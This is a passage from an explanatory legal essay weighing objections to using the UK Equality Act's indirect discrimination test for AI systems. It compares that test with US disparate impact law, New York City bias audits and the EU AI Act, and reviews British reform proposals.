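- Enough data and code, with confidentiality protections where necessary, for the other side's expert to repeat the analysis with different assumptions.

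## What are the objections to using this test as a general standard for AI?

One objection to using section 19 as a general standard for AI is that a deployer could commission an audit report that covers all of this and still not know whether its tool is lawful. Some lawyers also think the test is too easy to pass, others think it protects too few people, and the US government argues that laws of this kind push organisations into discriminating.

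### Too uncertain to follow in advance

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that the ban on indirect discrimination is an open-ended standard rather than a clear rule. Courts normally fill in the details of such a standard over time, but many AI disputes settle or never start. Weerts and colleagues also note that the EU's cases on proportionality are too few and too varied to determine the outcome of a new case in advance.

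One objection is that the test is too vague. The duty of surgeons and car makers to take reasonable care is just as vague, since no statute lists everything it involves, but professional guidelines and earlier cases supply the detail. Deployers of AI have little of either, so the comparison answers the objection only if someone writes the guidance.

Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers separate rules for each sector to one set for all AI. Britain could do this without a new statute, because the EHRC already issues codes of practice that courts must consider. A code on benefit checks could specify which error rates to record, how long officials may hold a payment and which alternatives to test. Courts would still decide how large a gap in error rates is lawful. Close cases would stay uncertain, but public bodies would know in advance that they should count their mistakes when they freeze people's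 only income.

### Too easy to justify

*Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (Hacker, 2018) makes the opposite objection, arguing that machine learning's statistical basis gives companies "a fast-track to justification" under EU law. Predicting something such as who will repay a loan is usually a legitimate aim, and a model that predicts well serves it. Because the model probably predicts better than people do, the company can also argue that no alternative would work as well. Hacker adds that the victim must then "prove the model wrong", perhaps by showing that its apparent accuracy comes from biased data, but victims rarely have access to the data.

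The argument leaves out the possibility of using a different model. As Kelly-Lyth points out, an employer should use an equally accurate but less biased system if it can reasonably get one.

High accuracy may also mean only that a model predicts an unfair world well. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU discrimination law is meant to change unequal conditions as well as stop new discrimination, so a developer whose fairness measure preserves existing bias may have more to justify. Kelly-Lyth would let courts ask why the features a model relies on are appropriate for the job. Weerts and colleagues add that a model can be accurate on test data and much less accurate in use, for instance because the population has changed.

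Hacker (2022), in *Discrimination and AI*, later argued more narrowly that a gap caused by bad data or bad modelling is generally not justified, while one that reflects a real difference between groups may be. On that view, the fraud tool's gap between groups A and B, which are equally honest, would be unlawful, but a gap between C and D, whose true fraud rates differ, might be lawful. Hacker concedes that these causes are hard to tell apart, but in Britain that difficulty should mostly hurt the deployer, which has to prove its justification.

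One objection is that courts may accept the efficiency of automation as a justification for its unequal effects. During the pandemic, the Treasury used an automated system to pay self-employed people grants based on their average profits over three years. The system made no allowance for maternity leave, so new mothers often got less. In *R (The Motherhood Plan) v HM Treasury* (2021), the High Court found no discrimination and said the system was justified anyway because it was quicker, cheaper, simpler and more resistant to fraud than human decisions. The Court of Appeal later accepted that the scheme put these women at a disadvantage, but agreed that it was justified. Hacker objects to this reasoning because automation is always quicker and cheaper. The Treasury could have let women declare their leave and had staff recalculate the grant, and it already allowed for maternity leave when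 deciding who was eligible.

That case supports Hacker's original argument less than it seems to. The claimants relied on human rights law and the public sector equality duty, and the judges asked only whether the policy was "manifestly without reasonable foundation", which is a less strict test than section 19. Hacker also describes a case in which a court in Bologna, Italy, found that Deliveroo's system for allocating shifts discriminated indirectly. The system marked riders down for missing shifts, even for good reasons such as illness or a strike, and the court held that this was not justified.

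Krupiy (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, fears that organisations will defend unequal error rates by saying they cannot afford data on every kind of disability, or people to replace the software, and favours banning AI decisions in some settings. A wish to save money is not enough on its own as a justification under *Heskett*, and disabled people have a separate right to reasonable adjustments, which might include an interview with a person. But an organisation with a tight budget could still succeed with this defence, and a ban would be simpler to enforce.

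Kelly-Lyth raises the harder problem that if one employer replaces biased managers with a somewhat less biased tool and another keeps its managers, the first has reduced discrimination but has also created the figures that a claimant needs. A court assessing proportionality should count the improvement in the employer's favour, but should not excuse the employer from looking for a better tool.

### Groups the Act leaves out

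*The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010* (Krupiy, 2024) argues that the Act's closed list of characteristics does not fit the way AI sorts people. For example, researchers found that language models rated people who said "she been pulling" as less intelligent than people who said "she's been pulling". Dialect is not a protected characteristic in Britain. Section 19 could still help if the dialect's speakers mostly belonged to one ethnic group, and section 19A might then help a white speaker whom a model marked down in the same way. Neither section would help people whose regional accent had no link to a protected group.

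Other groups exist only because a model sorts people that way. A model might, for example, treat everyone who fills in forms at 3 a.m. as a bad risk, though they may have nothing else in common. The argument for leaving such groups off the Act's list of protected characteristics is that discrimination law exists to protect people whom society has long excluded. Every predictive model also puts some group at a disadvantage, so an unlimited list would require every deployer to justify its model. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list, which ends in "other status", but in Britain people can enforce it only against public authorities, and only where the complaint relates to another Convention right. Data protection law is probably a better way to handle complaints about arbitrary scoring by companies.

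### Combined discrimination and section 14

The Act is also weak on people who face a disadvantage because of two characteristics at once. Suppose an audit finds these error rates among equal numbers of honest people:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| White | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Both groups | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A Black woman is five times as likely as a Black man or a white woman to have her payment delayed. If she has to claim race and sex discrimination separately, she cannot show a gap for either.

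Section 14 of the Act, on combined discrimination, would let someone claim that a defendant treated her less favourably because of a combination of two characteristics, such as race and sex. No government has brought it into force. Doing that would have little effect on unequal error rates because section 14 covers only direct discrimination, so Parliament would also have to amend section 19.

Courts may already be able to consider some kinds of disadvantage in combination. In *Ministry of Defence v DeBique* (2010), the army required a single mother from St Vincent to be available for duty at all hours, while immigration rules stopped her from bringing over a relative to look after her child. The Employment Appeal Tribunal considered the two rules together and upheld her claims of indirect sex and race discrimination. The EU court was less flexible in *Parris*, where, as Weerts and colleagues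 explain, it held that age and sexual orientation could not combine to create discrimination that neither created alone.

A pattern as neat as the one in the table must be rare. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database, most of the false matches were for Black women, but the overall rate for Black people was still far above the rate for white people. Those figures would therefore have supported a race claim. The larger risk is that the deployer narrows the average gap by improving results for Black men but not for Black women.

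Even people whom the Act covers usually have to sue individually. Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, argues that procedures built around individuals fail against algorithmic discrimination, and favours collective protection before harm occurs. British claimants can bring cases together, as 49 did in *Essop*, but nobody can bring a discrimination claim on behalf of everyone affected except those who opt out. The EHRC's powers only partly fill this gap.

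### The American quota objection

Almost any test or qualification has unequal results for some group. If unequal results can lead to a lawsuit, an employer may adjust the results to match the population, and some applicants will then lose jobs because of their race. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made this argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Disparate impact is the American term for indirect discrimination, and Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

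The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The US Supreme Court ruled that the city had intentionally discriminated against the firefighters who had passed, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

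British employers can also discriminate directly when they try to even out results between groups. Cheshire Police treated 127 applicants as equally qualified so that it could prefer candidates from under-represented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated directly against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man. The force was trying to become more diverse, not to avoid a section 19 claim, but the case shows that employers can be tempted to correct unequal results this way and that British law already forbids it. Section 19 also allows unequal results if the employer can justify them, as the Prison Service did in *Naeem*.

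The objection is much weaker when the test is applied to unequal *error* rates. A public body that stops wrongly delaying payments to honest people in group B does not have to pay fraudsters or favour anyone over a better candidate. It comes closer to a quota if it aims for equal selection rates regardless of who committed fraud, or closes the gap by wrongly flagging more people in group A. The Justice Department's objection is broader, because it regards even a neutral change as discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that picked the fairer of two equally accurate models might be breaking the law.

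### How American law differs, and where it stands

A Title VII claim in the United States has three steps. The claimant must identify a particular practice that causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

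The last step differs most from British law. The fraud tool illustrates the difference, although it concerns benefits rather than jobs. Its higher threshold would spare 247 honest people but catch 350 frauds instead of 400. An American claimant who proposed that threshold would probably lose because it is less effective, while a British court could decide that sparing those people justified missing 50 more frauds. American claimants also cannot win damages for hurt feelings in a disparate impact case.

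In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal job discrimination regulator, were unconstitutional. The Office reads Title VII as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Under that reading, Title VII would not cover most unequal error rates in AI, because they are unintentional.

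US federal agencies have been withdrawing their own disparate impact rules. The Education Department dropped its rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By the autumn, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

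Disparate impact is still law. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the DOJ opinion does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law survive. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions on whether to keep testing for this type of bias. An employer that stops testing could still face a private claim, and would have less evidence to defend itself.

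### Audits and risk management as rivals

New York City and the EU have rules that apply without anyone having to sue. Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use certain automated tools to hire or promote people only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer publishes a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, for sex, for race and for combinations of the two. A New York auditor would therefore have no difficulty with the table above of Black and white women and men.

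New York City's law on auditing hiring software sets no pass mark and ignores age and disability. It also doesn't require audits to report error rates, so a tool could do well in an audit while rejecting far more of the best-qualified women than of the best-qualified men. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. Because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

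The EU AI Act regulates how AI systems are developed. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, examine it for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. They may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if no other method is effective and they follow strict safeguards.

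These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Act does not say how large a gap is acceptable either. Writing about a draft of the Act, Hacker worried that developers would mostly certify their own systems and that much would depend on their goodwill.

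| | When it applies | Main requirement | Less discriminatory alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 19 | Usually after harm | Justify the disadvantage | Part of the deployer's case |
| Title VII | Usually after harm | Show business necessity | Claimant must prove one |
| New York City | Before use, then yearly | Audit selection rates and publish them | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Before sale and during use | Manage risks, including biased data | No separate test |

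New York's audits and the EU's duties produce records that a claimant under section 19 often lacks, but neither establishes whether a person has suffered unlawful discrimination, so they work better as additions to the British test than as replacements for it.

### Proposals for reform in Britain

In 2018 the government rejected a proposal on automated decisions at work because it said the Equality Act already protected workers against discrimination by algorithms. Kelly-Lyth largely agrees about the substance of the law, but her article proposes reinforcing it with mandatory impact assessments, which would make systems more transparent.

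The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, published a draft bill in 2024. If a worker alleged that an employer had discriminated by relying on AI, the employer would have to prove that neither it nor the system had discriminated. Currently, under *Efobi*, the worker must first establish facts that suggest discrimination. The bill would also treat the system's decisions as the employer's own, protect staff who relied on those decisions from personal liability, and extend the Act to how employers target job advertisements.

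An employer that could not disprove discrimination would still have a defence if it could show that it had not built or modified the system, had audited it for discrimination at every stage of the supply chain before using it, and had put monitored safeguards in place. The defence would give employers a strong reason to test, and the change in the burden of proof would have helped Mr Manjang, the Uber Eats courier. But the defence could leave a worker with no claim against an employer whose careful audit had missed the problem. Developers could still be liable, but a worker might have trouble identifying them or showing that the Act applied to them. Reversing the burden on a bare allegation would also encourage some weak claims. A fairer compromise would be to reverse it when the employer has no adequate audit to disclose.

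Krupiy wants Parliament to rethink protected characteristics altogether and let judges apply several tests to an AI system, but has not yet worked out the details. The government has been more cautious. In 2025 it asked for evidence on strengthening protection against combined discrimination. Its most concrete plan for addressing biased AI, the facial recognition framework of November 2026, would apply only to law enforcement.

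### What other countries could adopt

Any legislature could copy the order of section 19's questions, the deployer's burden of proving justification, and the rule that good intentions are no defence. But adopting the wording would not guarantee the same results as in Britain, because much depends on how judges read it. In *YS v NK*, a case about cuts to large pensions, an adviser to the EU court thought that any greater effect on men would merely reflect their higher earnings. After *Naeem*, a British court would not dismiss a disadvantage for that reason. Australia already bans indirect discrimination, but Sheard (2022) concludes that it needs new provisions specifically for employers' use of algorithms. In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection may limit what any such law can require.

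The public sector equality duty, which the police breached in *Bridges*, would also be worth adopting. To provide the same protection against companies, a country would have to go further than Britain has and require private deployers to measure their error rates before anyone complains.
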